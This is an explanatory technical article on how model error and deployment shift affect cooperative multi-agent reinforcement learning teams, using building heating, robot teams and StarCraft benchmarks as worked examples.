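# Model Error and Deployment Shift in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems

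## How a team is trained on a model and how deployment departs from it

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several decision-makers, called agents, learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. Applications include traffic signals, voltage control in power grids, drone swarms and heating in large buildings. The agents seldom train on the real system. *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a learning controller for a building typically needs millions of interactions, or years of data, to learn a good policy, and that letting it practise on a real building is risky. Engineers therefore train the agents in a virtual building, which is the nominal model, P0. The building where the trained agents then work is the deployment model. The two models never match exactly, and agents that have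 learned to coordinate their actions in the nominal model can fail to do so in the deployment model.

### A building with one agent per zone

*SustainGym* (Yeh, Li and colleagues, 2023) is a set of five simulated energy systems for testing learning algorithms. One is a building in which a separate agent heats each zone. Qu, Yeh and colleagues trained teams on this building in the climate of Tucson, Arizona, and then ran them in other climates, including Seattle's and New York's (*Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization*, 2026).

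A day in the building consists of 288 steps of five minutes. At every step the building has a state: the temperature of each zone, the temperatures of the outside air and the ground, the heat coming in from the sun and the heat that the occupants give off. In the version that Qu and colleagues use, no agent sees all of this. The agent for a zone observes its own zone's temperature and the four quantities that the zones have in common, but no other zone's temperature. It then picks a number between −1 and 1, which sets the heating for its zone. The whole team receives one common reward:

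r = −(1 − β) ‖a‖ − β ‖T_target − T‖

Here a lists the agents' actions, T the zone temperatures and T_target the desired temperatures. The bars denote the length of a list, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and β sets the weight of comfort against energy. For example, suppose there are two zones and β = 0.5. If the agents choose 0.6 and 0.8 while their zones are 3 and 4 degrees off target, the energy term has length 1, the comfort term has length 5, and the reward is −0.5 − 2.5 = −3.

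How much an action adds to the team's energy term depends on what the other agent does at the same moment. If the first agent had heated alone, the term would have been 0.6, so the second agent's 0.8 adds only 0.4. Any heat that passes through the wall between them makes their choices interact further.

The standard formal description of such a task is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines it by the parts below.

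| Part | Meaning | In the building |
|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 to n | The decision-makers | One per zone |
| State s | Everything that bears on what happens next | All temperatures, sun, occupants |
| Joint action a | One action from every agent | The heating setting of every zone |
| Transition model P | Probabilities of each next state, given s and a | How the building warms, cools and fills over five minutes |
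| Common reward r(s, a) | One number for the whole team | The formula above |
| Observation o_i | What agent i sees of the state | Its own zone and the shared conditions |
| Discount factor γ | Weight of a reward one step later | About 0.997 |

An agent that sees only part of the state benefits from memory. The agent for one zone cannot read the temperature next door, but if its own zone cools faster than expected for the weather, the neighbouring zone is probably cold. Each agent therefore acts on its history h_i, the record of its own observations and actions so far. An agent's policy is a rule that turns its histories into actions, and the joint policy is the collection of all the agents' policies. The team's aim is to find the joint policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of discounted rewards.

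Finding the best joint policy by search is infeasible except in very small problems. Amato's counting formula gives an agent with two possible observations and two actions 128 deterministic policies over three steps, so a pair of such agents has 16,384 joint policies. Over five steps the pair has about 4.6 × 10^18, and the building runs for 288 steps.

### Learning together, acting alone

A single central controller can learn and act for all the agents, but it needs constant communication with every zone, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Alternatively, each agent can learn entirely by itself. The most common arrangement, centralized training with decentralized execution, lies between these two. During training, the learning program may use anything the simulator can supply, including the full state and the other agents' policies. After training,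 each agent acts only on its own history.

Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, traces the idea to 1950s team decision theory and notes that nobody seems to have defined it formally. Amato's broad working definition covers any information or coordination during learning that will be missing during execution. Of the three arrangements, only this one requires a separate training phase, which is why the nominal model matters so much to it. The extra information comes from the simulator, so the agents learn how their actions fit together entirely under P0.

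Value factorization is a widely used way to carry out the scheme. Q_tot(h, a) is the expected return if the team, with joint history h, takes joint action a now and acts as well as possible afterwards. At deployment, the team cannot search for the joint action with the highest Q_tot, because no agent has the joint history. The search would also be large, because ten zones with five heating levels each have 9,765,625 joint actions. Value factorization gives each agent a function Q_i(h_i, a_i) of its own history and action, and builds Q_tot from these functions. Each agent then compares five values and takes the action with the highest.

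This works only if the joint action maximizes Q_tot whenever every agent takes an action that maximizes its own Q_i. This requirement is called individual-global-max. If several actions maximize an agent's Q_i, the requirement must hold whichever one the agent takes.

The simplest way to meet it is addition. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, set

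Q_tot(h, a) = Q_1(h_1, a_1) + … + Q_n(h_n, a_n).

A sum is largest when each term is largest, so the condition holds automatically. The method, called VDN, requires no rewards for individual agents. At each training step, the program computes a target equal to the common reward plus γ times the sum of every agent's highest value at its next history. It then adjusts all the agents' networks so that the sum of their values for the actions just taken moves towards that target. Sunehag and colleagues found that VDN outperformed both a fully centralized learner and agents that each learned independently using the team's reward.

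Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), point out that an individual term Q_i is strictly a utility and does not estimate an expected return by itself. Adding 0.3 to all of one agent's values and subtracting 0.3 from all of another's leaves the team's total value and behaviour unchanged.

Addition is also restrictive. Qu and colleagues give an example with two agents and two actions each, in which the joint values are these:

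| | Agent 2 takes action 1 | Agent 2 takes action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 takes action 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Agent 1 takes action 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

If these values were sums of per-agent terms, switching agent 1 from action 1 to action 2 would gain the same amount in both columns. It gains 0.3 in the left column and 0.1 in the right. The closest sum, in the least-squares sense, is off by 0.05 in every cell. It still ranks the lower-left cell highest, so VDN would make the right decision here despite its errors in the values, but this is not guaranteed in general.

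Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018) observed in *QMIX* that Q_tot need not be a sum to meet the condition, as long as it never falls when any one Q_i rises. Starting from any joint action, we can replace each agent's action in turn with the one that maximizes its Q_i. Each replacement raises that Q_i or leaves it unchanged, so Q_tot never falls, and the final joint action is at least as good as the first. QMIX feeds the agents' values into a small mixing network whose weights cannot be negative. A second network sets those weights from the full state. Neither network is needed after training, so the agents keep only their own Q_i.

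QMIX can represent the table above exactly. Let agent 1's value be x = 0 for action 1 and x = 1 for action 2, and let agent 2's be y = 1 for action 1 and y = 0 for action 2. The function 0.4 + 0.1x + 0.3y + 0.2xy reproduces all four cells and increases with both x and y.

Monotone mixing cannot represent the team's values when an agent's better action depends on what a teammate does at the same step. Suppose a team earns 1.0 if both agents take action 1, 0.8 if both take action 2, and nothing if they differ. Agent 1 should prefer whichever action agent 2 takes, but Q_1 can rank agent 1's actions in only one order. The agents' values can still meet the individual-global-max condition if each agent rates action 1 higher. Monotonicity is therefore sufficient but not necessary for that condition, as Rashid and colleagues acknowledge, and later methods such as QPLEX drop it to represent more of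 the functions that the condition allows.

All these values depend on the transition model P. If P changes, so does Q_tot, but the agents keep maximizing the Q_i they learned under P0.

### Four sources of mismatch

**Estimation error from finite data.** Even a model with the right structure contains numbers estimated from limited data. Suppose one of them is the chance that a meeting room fills up at nine on a Monday, and it did so on 40 of the 50 Mondays logged. The estimate is 0.80, with a standard error of about 0.06. More data shrinks the error, but halving it takes four times as many Mondays, or nearly four years of logging.

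More data does not help if a model has the wrong form, meaning that its equations cannot describe the building. The code documentation of SustainGym describes its building as a resistance-capacitance model with a nonlinear residual. In the resistance-capacitance part, a zone stores heat much as a capacitor stores charge, and heat leaks between zones like current through a resistor. A simpler model might have one fixed leakage rate between two zones that are in fact joined by a door. Suppose heat passes at 10 watts per degree of temperature difference when the door is shut and at 50 when it is open. If the door is open half the time, the fitted rate will settle near 30, which is wrong at every minute of the day, and another year of data will only make the engineers more confident in it. Detailed physical simulation narrows the gap between model and building but requires more data and modelling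 effort. Yeh and colleagues concede that some gap between their simulations and real hardware is inevitable.

**A lasting change between training and use.** The model may have described the training conditions perfectly, but those conditions then change. Another SustainGym system schedules electric car charging using real records from Caltech, where drivers' arrival and departure times shifted markedly in early 2020, with the onset of COVID-19. A controller trained on 2019 data would have faced different driver behaviour in 2020 even if the model had no errors. Yeh and colleagues distinguish such changes from simulator error because the transition model itself has changed, while the states, actions and rewards have not. Moving a team from Tucson to New York is a change of this kind. So is installing it in a second building, since, according to *Distributed Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning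 Framework for Whole-building HVAC Control* (2021), layout, equipment and occupancy can make the dynamics of two buildings very different.

**Drift during use.** The deployment model can also keep changing after the team starts work. *Active Reinforcement Learning for Robust Building Control* (2023) notes that designers usually train building controllers on normal weather and that control often fails when the weather turns extreme or shifts with the climate. A heat pump that loses a little output every month also changes the deployment model, on a smaller scale. In these cases, a test in the first week is weak evidence of how the team will perform in the third year.

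Each source of mismatch needs a different fix. Estimation error can be reduced by logging more data, while a model with the wrong form needs new equations. A lasting change requires retraining once the new conditions are known, and drift may require retraining repeatedly. In practice these sources occur together, and it is hard to tell from a week of poor returns which one is responsible. Robust training does not require knowing the cause, because it prepares the team for a set of transition models around P0.

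### Problems that resemble model error

In all four cases the agents behave as trained, but the world responds differently to their joint action. Several related problems have a different structure. With a faulty or hostile teammate, the transition model stays the same but some agents stop following their policies. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) addresses this problem. With tampered observations, the building behaves as expected but a thermostat reads three degrees too high. An unfamiliar partner may be competent but have learned different habits of coordination in another training run. Risk aversion, which Shen, Ma and colleagues address in *RiskQ* (2023), applies even when the model is exactly right, because a team that knows the probabilities still wants to avoid a rare, very bad outcome.

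A single agent cannot always tell these departures apart, because a teammate who acts strangely and a building that reacts strangely can produce the same readings. They can be distinguished only when the transition model conditions on all the agents' actions. The distinction also matters in practice. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran more than 82,000 experiments with disturbances to observations, actions and environments, and found that robustness to one type did not carry over to the others. A team's success with noisy sensors is therefore poor evidence that it can handle a new climate.

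### Two measures of the damage

A simple measure of a mismatch's effect is the raw drop, which is the return of the trained policy on the nominal model minus its return at deployment. It is easy to compute, but it can be misread because it includes losses that no policy could avoid. For example, a cold city costs more to heat under any policy. Deployment regret removes that effect. It is the return of the best policy for the deployment model minus the return of the trained policy, both measured at deployment.

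Suppose a team earns −900 a day on the nominal model, and its owners install it in two other cities. The figures are invented.

| | Cold city | Mild city |
|---|---|---|
| Trained team, nominal model | −900 | −900 |
| Trained team, at deployment | −3,600 | −700 |
| Best team for that city | −3,450 | −300 |
| Raw drop | 2,700 | −200 |
| Deployment regret | 150 | 400 |

The raw drop in return is the sum of the regret and the difference between the trained team's nominal return and the best return available at deployment. In the cold city, this difference accounts for 2,550 of the 2,700 drop, and a team made for the place would have done only 150 better. If the trained team was the best possible on the nominal model, this difference measures exactly how much harder the new conditions are, and no training method could have removed it. The regret was larger in the mild city, even though the team's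 return went up there. The team wasted 400 a day, perhaps by heating rooms that would have warmed by themselves.

Computing regret requires knowing the best policy for the deployment model, which is usually unknown. For a team, the fair comparison is with the best decentralized joint policy. A central controller that sees every zone might do better than any set of separate agents, so regret measured against it would combine the loss from decentralization with the loss from model error.

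A practical substitute is to train a second policy on the new conditions and test both there, as Yeh and colleagues did. For the building, which had a single controller in these tests, they compared policies trained on data from summer 2004 and winter 2003. The winter-trained policies did much better on the winter data, so the summer-trained ones had clearly fallen well short of what was achievable. For a data centre scheduling jobs around the carbon intensity of the grid, the shift between 2019 and 2021 made essentially no difference. For a gas-fired power plant, the result was reversed. Policies trained with 300 megawatts of wind power on the grid did worse under those conditions than policies trained with no wind power, for both single controllers and teams.

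True regret cannot be negative, since no policy can outperform the best one. Yeh and colleagues suspect that the more variable conditions were harder to learn in, which would make the second policy a poor benchmark. Every estimate of this kind has the same weakness, because a learned policy can at most equal the best one. Apart from sampling noise, the measured gap therefore understates the regret. The data centre's gap of roughly zero could equally mean that both policies were nearly optimal or that both fell short by the same amount.

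## Why model error can cost a team more than a single agent

Qu and colleagues expect an imperfect model to hurt a team more than a single agent. Each agent sees only part of the situation and depends on what the others do, so small mismatches can, in their words, "cascade into coordination failures". They cite two works in support, one on robots that track a moving target and one on learning in very large groups, but neither shows such a cascade.

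In *Decentralized Multi-Robot Cooperation with Auctioned POMDPs*, Capitan, Spaan and colleagues (2012) describe a severe mismatch between the communication that planning models assume and the communication that real robots have. In their system, each robot shares its beliefs about the target with its neighbours and bids at every decision for a role, such as following the target from the north. They come closest to testing the cascade in the longer journal version, where they slowed the sharing of beliefs in one set of simulations and discarded a growing share of the bids in another. With slower sharing the robots picked conflicting roles more often, and with fewer bids they were less certain of the target's position. In both cases the decline was gradual.

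The robots in the physical experiments also had a wrong model. In the model, the target moved to any neighbouring two-metre cell with equal probability, but the real target followed a path. A team of four still ran for more than half an hour. Robots whose beliefs differed sometimes chose the same role, but the assignments settled as their estimates of the target's position improved. The team therefore recovered without a cascade of errors, although Capitan and colleagues had built the system to tolerate such problems. They did not measure how much better a team with a correct model would have done.

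The other cited work, *Reinforcement learning in many-agent settings under partial observability* (He, Doshi and Banerjee, 2022), is about scale. It deals with tasks where the outcome depends on how many agents take each action, not on which agents take it. A hundred agents with three actions each have about 5 × 10^47 joint actions but only 5,151 possible combinations of these counts. According to the abstract, the method's predictions of the group's behaviour become more accurate as the group grows, which is, if anything, evidence against a cascade.

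*Many-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, an earlier preprint by He, Doshi and Banerjee (2021), contains a small example of the loss a wrong model can cause. Four workers in a simulated company each choose to serve themselves, the group or a balance of both. Treating the group's reward as if it arose separately within each pair of workers leads to joint actions worth 12, when the best is worth 13. This error is in the model of the reward, and it lowers the value by about 8%.

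So the claim has to rest on argument. The usual argument is that errors accumulate over time, a larger team has more of them, many tasks fail if any one agent fails, and agents acting separately cannot tell that the model is wrong.

### Errors accumulate over time

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty*, compute it as half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that the two distributions give to each outcome. If a robot's move always succeeds in the simulator but succeeds 95% of the time in reality, the distance is 0.05.

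Suppose that, for every state and joint action, the nominal and deployment models are at most ε apart in their predictions of the next state. Rewards lie between 0 and R, and the discount factor is γ. Fix a joint policy, and let V0(s) be its expected return from state s on the nominal model and V(s) its expected return at deployment. Both lie between 0 and R/(1 − γ). The immediate reward is the same under both models, so the difference comes entirely from what happens next:

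V(s) − V0(s) = γ (E_P[V0(s′)] − E_P0[V0(s′)]) + γ E_P[V(s′) − V0(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state, and E_P and E_P0 are averages under the deployment and nominal models. The first bracket compares two averages of the same function. At worst, the change of model moves probability ε from the best next state to the worst, so the averages differ by at most ε times the function's range, or εR/(1 − γ). The last term is at most γ times D, where D is the largest gap between V and V0 at any state. Therefore

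D ≤ γεR/(1 − γ) + γD, which gives D ≤ γεR/(1 − γ)².

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) reflects the number of steps at which something can go wrong, and the other reflects the number of later steps it can affect. The result also covers agents with memory, since we can treat their histories as part of the state.

With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the highest possible return is 100. An error of 0.001 per step then allows a loss of 9.9, and an error of 0.01 allows a loss of 99. As a share of the highest possible return, the allowed loss is γε/(1 − γ), which grows as the horizon gets longer. At the building's discount factor of about 0.997, an error of 0.001 allows a loss of a third of the highest possible return.

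These figures are upper bounds on the loss. How close a team's actual loss comes to the bound depends mostly on whether the team can recover from a mishap. Suppose a team earns 1 at every step and, under the nominal model, would do so forever. At deployment, it has probability ε at each step of falling into a state that earns nothing. The table gives the loss of return for γ = 0.99.

| Error per step | Ceiling | Team never recovers | Team recovers after one step |
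|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 | 0.98 |

At the smaller error, the upper bound is nearly exact for a drone that crashes, but about a hundred times too high for a team that can recover at the next step.

The same inequality bounds deployment regret. If the trained policy was the best one on the nominal model, its regret is at most 2D, because the change of model can lower its return by at most D and raise another policy's return by at most D.

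The bound is much less useful for quantities that vary continuously. If a simulator predicts exactly 20.00 degrees and the room reaches exactly 20.01, the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, because the two distributions have no outcome in common. The bound would then allow a total loss, even though the error is trivial.

The derivation does not depend on the number of agents, so the same inequality applies to a single robot vacuum cleaner and a swarm of drones. Accumulation over time therefore explains why long tasks are fragile, but not why teams should be more fragile than single agents. If team size matters, it must affect ε or the reward.

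### A larger team has more to get wrong

Suppose each of N agents has a local state, such as its position, that changes independently of the others, and the model of each agent's movement is off by at most ε. We can run the nominal and deployment models side by side, with their random draws matched so that each agent ends up in the same place in both with probability at least 1 − ε. All N agents then end up in the same places with probability at least (1 − ε)^N, so the error in the joint transition model is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^N.

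With ε = 0.01, this limit is about 0.02 for two agents, 0.10 for ten and 0.63 for a hundred. The joint error reaches the limit when something happens in reality that is impossible in the simulator. For example, a robot's wheel might never slip in simulation but slip on 1% of steps on a real floor. With a hundred robots, the chance that at least one slips at a given step is 63%.

Other errors of the same size add up far more slowly. If an event has probability 0.50 for each of a hundred agents in the simulator and 0.51 in reality, the formula still allows a joint error of 0.63, but the actual error is only about 0.08. Both typically produce fifty events, give or take five, so a shift of one in the average is hard to detect.

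The joint error also depends on whether the agents' errors are independent. If all the agents go wrong together or not at all, as they might when a heatwave reaches every zone of a building on the same afternoon, the joint error is no larger than the error for one agent.

Size alone does not make a team proportionally worse off unless one agent's failure also spoils the work of the others. Suppose ten agents each have an error of 0.001. Their joint error can reach 0.00996, which raises the earlier bound on lost return at γ = 0.99 from 9.9 to 98.6 out of 100. But if the agents do separate jobs, each according to its own state, and the team earns the average of their individual rewards, each agent's return can fall by at most 9.9, and so can the average. The team has ten times as many chances to go wrong, but each error affects only a tenth of the reward.

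### Tasks that need every agent

Two robots have to lift a beam. Each makes five moves to reach its end of the beam, and at step 6 both lift without checking whether the other has arrived. If both are in place, the team earns 10. If exactly one is, the beam tips and the team loses 10. If neither is, nothing happens. In the simulator every move succeeds, so the team's expected return is 10. On the real floor, each move fails with probability 0.05, independently of the others, and a robot with a failed move does not arrive in time.

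A robot completes its five moves with probability 0.95^5, or 0.774. A lone robot that earned 10 for arriving would therefore have an expected reward of 7.74. In a pair, both robots arrive with probability 0.599, exactly one with probability 0.350, and neither with probability 0.051. The pair's expected reward depends on how the task rewards each of these outcomes.

| Task | Expected reward on the real floor | Loss compared with the simulator |
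|---|---|---|
| One robot must arrive, working alone | 7.74 | 2.26 |
| Both must arrive; one alone earns 0 | 5.99 | 4.01 |
| Both must arrive; one alone costs 10 | 2.49 | 7.51 |
| Either robot is enough | 9.49 | 0.51 |

The robots, the floor and the model error are the same in every row. With the penalty, the pair loses more than three times as much as the lone robot. If either robot can do the job, the pair is less fragile than the lone robot. It loses less than a quarter as much because the second robot is a spare.

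The pattern is clearest when failures are rare. If each move fails 1% of the time, the lone robot loses 0.49, the pair that needs both robots loses 0.96, and the pair with the penalty loses 1.89, a ratio of roughly 1:2:4. The pair has two robots that might fail, and with the penalty each failure changes the outcome by 20 points, from a gain of 10 to a loss of 10. The redundant pair loses only 0.02 because both robots have to fail, which is rare.

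Adding robots strengthens both effects. If five robots must all arrive, the chance of success falls to 28%, and with ten it falls to 8%. But if the beam needs two robots and the owners send three, the expected reward without the penalty rises from 5.99 to 8.70, above the lone robot's 7.74. So a larger team can be more or less robust than a smaller one, depending on how many robots can fail to arrive without the task failing.

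Correlated failures remove the difference between the tasks. If one patch of wet floor stops both robots or neither, both arrive with probability 0.774, and the expected reward is 7.74 in every row. Neither robot arrives without the other, so there is no danger of the beam tipping and no benefit from a spare robot. A shift that affects all agents in the same way, like a move to a colder city, may therefore do less damage to coordination than a fault that affects only one of them.

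Real applications include both kinds of task. In a 2014 summary of their work, Capitan and colleagues advise against strong coupling between robots because tightly coordinated joint actions are often hard to carry out and unlikely to succeed. This is a general observation that they did not measure, but the beam example shows why it could be true. Their own tracking task depends less on each robot. In simulations with up to twenty robots, performance improved little beyond six or eight, so a large team could probably lose a member without performing much worse.

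The losses in the table are raw drops, so they include losses that no policy could avoid. For the pair with the penalty, the deployment regret is zero if the lift has to happen at step 6. When one robot has arrived, there is a 77% chance that its partner has too, so lifting still has the higher expected return, and no other decentralized policy would earn more than 2.49. If the robots may retry a failed move and wait a step or two longer before lifting, they can avoid much of the loss.

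### Agents that cannot compare notes

Everything so far applies equally to a single controller with many moving parts. One computer steering both robots by radio would face the same slippery floor and the same beam, but it could see when only one robot had arrived and call off the lift. It would therefore earn 5.99 instead of 2.49. In this example, the difference of 3.50 is the loss from acting on separate histories.

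The robots incur this loss because they rely on the nominal model instead of communicating. In the simulator, a robot that has completed five moves can be certain that its partner has done the same, so it doesn't need to check. On the real floor, the chance that its partner has also completed all five is only 77%, but the successful robot's own record shows no sign of a problem. A robot that slips has evidence of the error but no way to share it with its partner.

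The heated building gives a subtler example. Suppose the agents trained with the door between two zones shut, when heat passes at 10 watts per degree of temperature difference. At deployment the door is propped open, and heat passes at 50 watts per degree. Zone 1 is at 21 degrees and zone 2 is at 20, so 50 watts flow from zone 1 to zone 2. Neither agent can read the other's thermometer, but each can detect the flow from how quickly its own zone warms or cools.

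In the training building, a flow of 50 watts meant a difference of five degrees, so agent 1 behaves as though its neighbour were at 16 degrees, and agent 2 as though its neighbour were at 25. If agent 2 has learned that a much warmer neighbour will soon heat its zone, it turns its own heating down. Agent 1 has learned that a neighbour at 16 degrees will be heating at full power. Because the team's energy term penalises a second heater less than the first, agent 1 turns its own heating up and ends up warming both zones. Each agent has responded sensibly to its own readings. If they could compare temperatures, a difference of one degree alongside a flow of 50 watts would show that the wall between them was not the one they trained with.

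Errors most plausibly cascade through the agents' reliance on one another's behavior. He, Doshi and Banerjee (2024) point out that centralized training produces policies whose performance depends on the other agents behaving as the training assumed. In a cooperative team, that assumption can fail without any agent deliberately breaking it. A change in the building alters one agent's history, so its unchanged policy chooses different actions, and its teammates' expectations of it become wrong too.

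Separate histories also make it harder to notice that something has changed. Suppose four robots trained with a slip rate of 0.05, and the prior probability that the true rate is 0.20 is 10%. Each robot then slips once in five moves. That record is about twice as likely at the higher rate, so each robot's own record raises the probability only to 18%. Together, the four records are about sixteen times as likely at the higher rate, which raises it to 65%. A controller with all four records would have good reason to change the plan, but a robot with only its own record would not. Policies trained only on the nominal model are even less able to respond, because their training never required them to account for another slip rate.

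In physical experiments by Capitan and colleagues, three robots tracked a fourth for fifteen minutes under each of three methods. Their average error in estimating the target's position was about 4 metres when they shared beliefs and bid for roles, just under 7 metres when they shared beliefs without coordinating roles, and 9.4 to 10.5 metres when they bid for roles without sharing beliefs. Each method was run once, and the robots pooled information about where the target was, not about whether their model was right. The result therefore supports the weaker point that a team can perform much worse when its members cannot combine what they see.

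Agents can partly compensate for this by observing one another. In the method that He and colleagues extended to large groups, each agent keeps a set of possible models of every teammate and updates their probabilities from its own noisy observations. This could reveal that a teammate is behaving unexpectedly. But the update depends on how likely the agent assumes each observation is, given everyone's actions. If those assumptions are wrong, the agent may attribute the effects of a change in the environment to its teammate.

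Communication does not always help either. Capitan and colleagues note that robots passing their beliefs around a loop can count the same observation more than once, which would make the whole team too confident in one robot's mistake. They also suggest that when the radio fails, a robot could predict its teammates' bids from the last shared belief, but they expect those predictions to get worse the longer the outage lasts.

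### When a small change reverses the best policy

Shi and colleagues argue that robustness is even more important with several agents than with one, because interactions between agents can make outcomes unstable. They illustrate this with a game between a fisher and a police officer. In each round, the fisher chooses to fish legally or illegally and the officer chooses whether to patrol. Illegal fishing brings a punishment with probability p, and after 100 punishments the fisher loses their licence.

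The fisher gets a reward of −1 for fishing legally. Fishing illegally gives −20 if punished and 0 if not, which averages −20p, where p is the probability of punishment. The fisher therefore prefers to fish illegally if p is below 0.05 and legally if it is above. The officer gets 1 for staying in, whatever the fisher does. Patrolling gives the officer 0 if the fishing is legal and 3 − 2p on average if it is illegal, so the officer prefers to patrol only when the fishing is illegal.

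A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. The only equilibrium in city A, where p = 0.049, is illegal fishing with patrols, while the only one in city B, where p = 0.051, is legal fishing without patrols. A difference of 0.002 in one parameter therefore reverses both players' behaviour. If the game lasts long enough, the fisher in city A loses the licence, while the fisher in city B is never punished.

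The rewards per round show how much this matters to the players.

| Policies | City A (p = 0.049) | City B (p = 0.051) |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal fishing, patrols | Fisher −0.98, officer 2.902 | Fisher −1.02, officer 2.898 |
| Legal fishing, no patrols | Fisher −1, officer 1 | Fisher −1, officer 1 |

Moving either pair of policies to the other city barely changes the payoffs. The fisher who trained in city A loses 0.04 a round in city B, and the officer loses 0.004. Even losing the licence leaves the average rewards unchanged. The game contains no catastrophic drop in payoffs, although Shi and colleagues introduce it to illustrate how a slight change in the environment might cause one. It does show that training on two nearly identical models can produce opposite policies.

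In the robust version of the game, each player prepares for any p within 0.005 of the local value. The fisher in city A must then allow for p = 0.054, at which illegal fishing earns −1.08, and so fishes legally, as the fisher in city B does. But by the same calculation, the robust fisher switches to legal fishing at a local value of 0.045, so cities at 0.044 and 0.046 would now get opposite equilibria.

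The game also depends on a conflict of interest that cooperative teams do not have. As p passes 0.05, the fisher's equilibrium reward hardly changes, because the fisher's two options are worth almost the same there. The officer's reward drops abruptly from 2.9 to 1 because it depends on the fisher's choice, which the fisher makes for different reasons. In a team with a common reward, no agent depends on another in this way. The best joint policy can still change abruptly when the model changes slightly, but the return of any fixed joint policy changes continuously, as the bound on accumulated errors guarantees. The best achievable return is the highest of these, so it cannot jump either. Near the point where the best policy changes, the old and new policies are worth nearly the same, so choosing the wrong one loses little reward.

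For example, suppose two agents each choose depot A or depot B. Meeting at A earns the team 1. Depot B has a load worth 20 with probability p, so meeting there earns 20p on average. If they go to different depots, they earn nothing. A team trained at p = 0.049 goes to A. If the true value is 0.051, meeting at B would earn 1.02 on average, so the team's regret is only 0.02.

The danger returns if the agents keep learning separately after deployment. One may estimate p at 0.049 and go to A while the other estimates it at 0.051 and goes to B. They then earn nothing, so a disagreement of 0.002 causes a loss of 1.02, about fifty times the earlier loss. A team that keeps updating its policies therefore needs its agents to agree on an estimate before any of them acts on it, even if that estimate is slightly wrong.

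## Measured failures of teams trained without robustness

Researchers have argued that a wrong model should hurt a team, but they have measured the damage less often. Part of the reason is that the most popular benchmark for cooperative learning hardly varied, so a team could score well without learning to respond to anything new.

### A benchmark that changed very little

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) consists of 14 small battles in the video game StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each unit on one side, and the game's own software controls the other side. Each battle always begins with the same units in the same places.

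In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained teams that could not see the battle. Each agent received only its own number and the current time step, so it could learn only a schedule of actions. The researchers first used MAPPO, which adjusts the agents' policies directly instead of deriving them from learned values. On several maps these blind teams did as well as teams that could see, and on others they did worse but still won often. The researchers then trained blind teams with QMIX on the maps that MAPPO's blind teams had not fully solved, which left only four maps where no blind team learned a good policy.

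This is possible because, with a fixed starting point and deterministic transitions, the same actions always lead to the same states. Some optimal joint policy can therefore choose actions from the timestep alone, without using observations. Such a policy cannot adjust to a change in the deployment model. For example, if an enemy starts a little further away, the agents still fire at the scheduled time.

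Ellis and colleagues built a second benchmark, SMACv2, which draws the unit types and starting positions at random in every episode, and trained new teams on it. They did not test SMAC-trained teams on altered maps. No blind team learned a good policy on any SMACv2 map, and ordinary teams won far less often than on SMAC, especially when outnumbered. But SMACv2 uses the same probabilities in training and testing, so it measures how well a team copes with variety it has trained on, and a team that does well on it could still fail when the probabilities change.

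SMAC also hid the problem of separate histories. Its units start close together and see farther than they can shoot, so most of what matters to one agent is visible to its teammates. Ellis and colleagues built a variant with six agents against five enemies in which only the first agent to spot an enemy can keep seeing it. Teams struggled to reach even modest win rates. When every agent could see every enemy in range, some teams came close to solving the task. Each team played under the rules it had trained on, so the gap comes from having to act on separate information, not from model error.

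### Robots whose actions take different times

*Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest measured failure from a change in dynamics. The researchers used centralized training with decentralized execution to teach a team of small robot cars, which carry hollow blocks and folding ramps, to build the letters "TPX".

In the training simulator, every robot's action is completed before any robot chooses again. On real robots, actions take different amounts of time. A car starting from rest might take a second to drive one block's length, a car already moving takes less, and a sequence with turns takes longer. Some robots are therefore still busy when the next time step arrives, and they complete their old action before accepting a new one. As a result, the same joint action from the same state can lead to a different next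 state, which is a change in the transition model.

To measure the effect, Zhao and colleagues used a second simulator that reproduces the uneven timing. The team completed the letters in 96.9% of episodes in the training simulator and 46.7% in the second one. The lower figure represents 14 successes in 30 episodes, ten for each of three training runs. The runs differed widely, with a standard deviation of 20.5 percentage points. The size of the drop is therefore uncertain, but chance is very unlikely to explain all of it.

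The second simulator was too slow to train a team from scratch, but Zhao and colleagues retrained the team in the fast simulator in several ways, which gives a partial comparison.

| Training | Success in the training simulator | Success in the second simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.9% | 46.7% |
| 30% of actions replaced at random by a stop | 90.0% | 50.0% |
| Episodes started from states met in the second simulator | 98.5% | 66.7% |
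| Both changes | 99.4% | 76.7% |

Random stops alone added one success in 30 episodes. Starting from new states helped more, although Zhao and colleagues describe collecting only 15 of them, by taking the first state of five segments from each of three recorded runs. One policy succeeded in about 77% of episodes, so the best policy must do at least that well, apart from sampling error. Roughly 30 points or more of the 50-point raw drop are therefore deployment regret. The other 20 could reflect harder conditions or imperfect retraining.

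These figures compare two simulators. Zhao and colleagues also ran physical robots and mention a relatively low success rate for directly transferred policies, but they give no hardware percentages. Larger hardware tests have become practical, and *JaxRobotarium* (2025) describes more than 200 deployments on a shared robot test bed, covering four learning algorithms and eight coordination tasks. But the collision-avoidance routine that adjusts the robots' commands uses a different solver on the hardware than in simulation, so the same commands may produce different motion.

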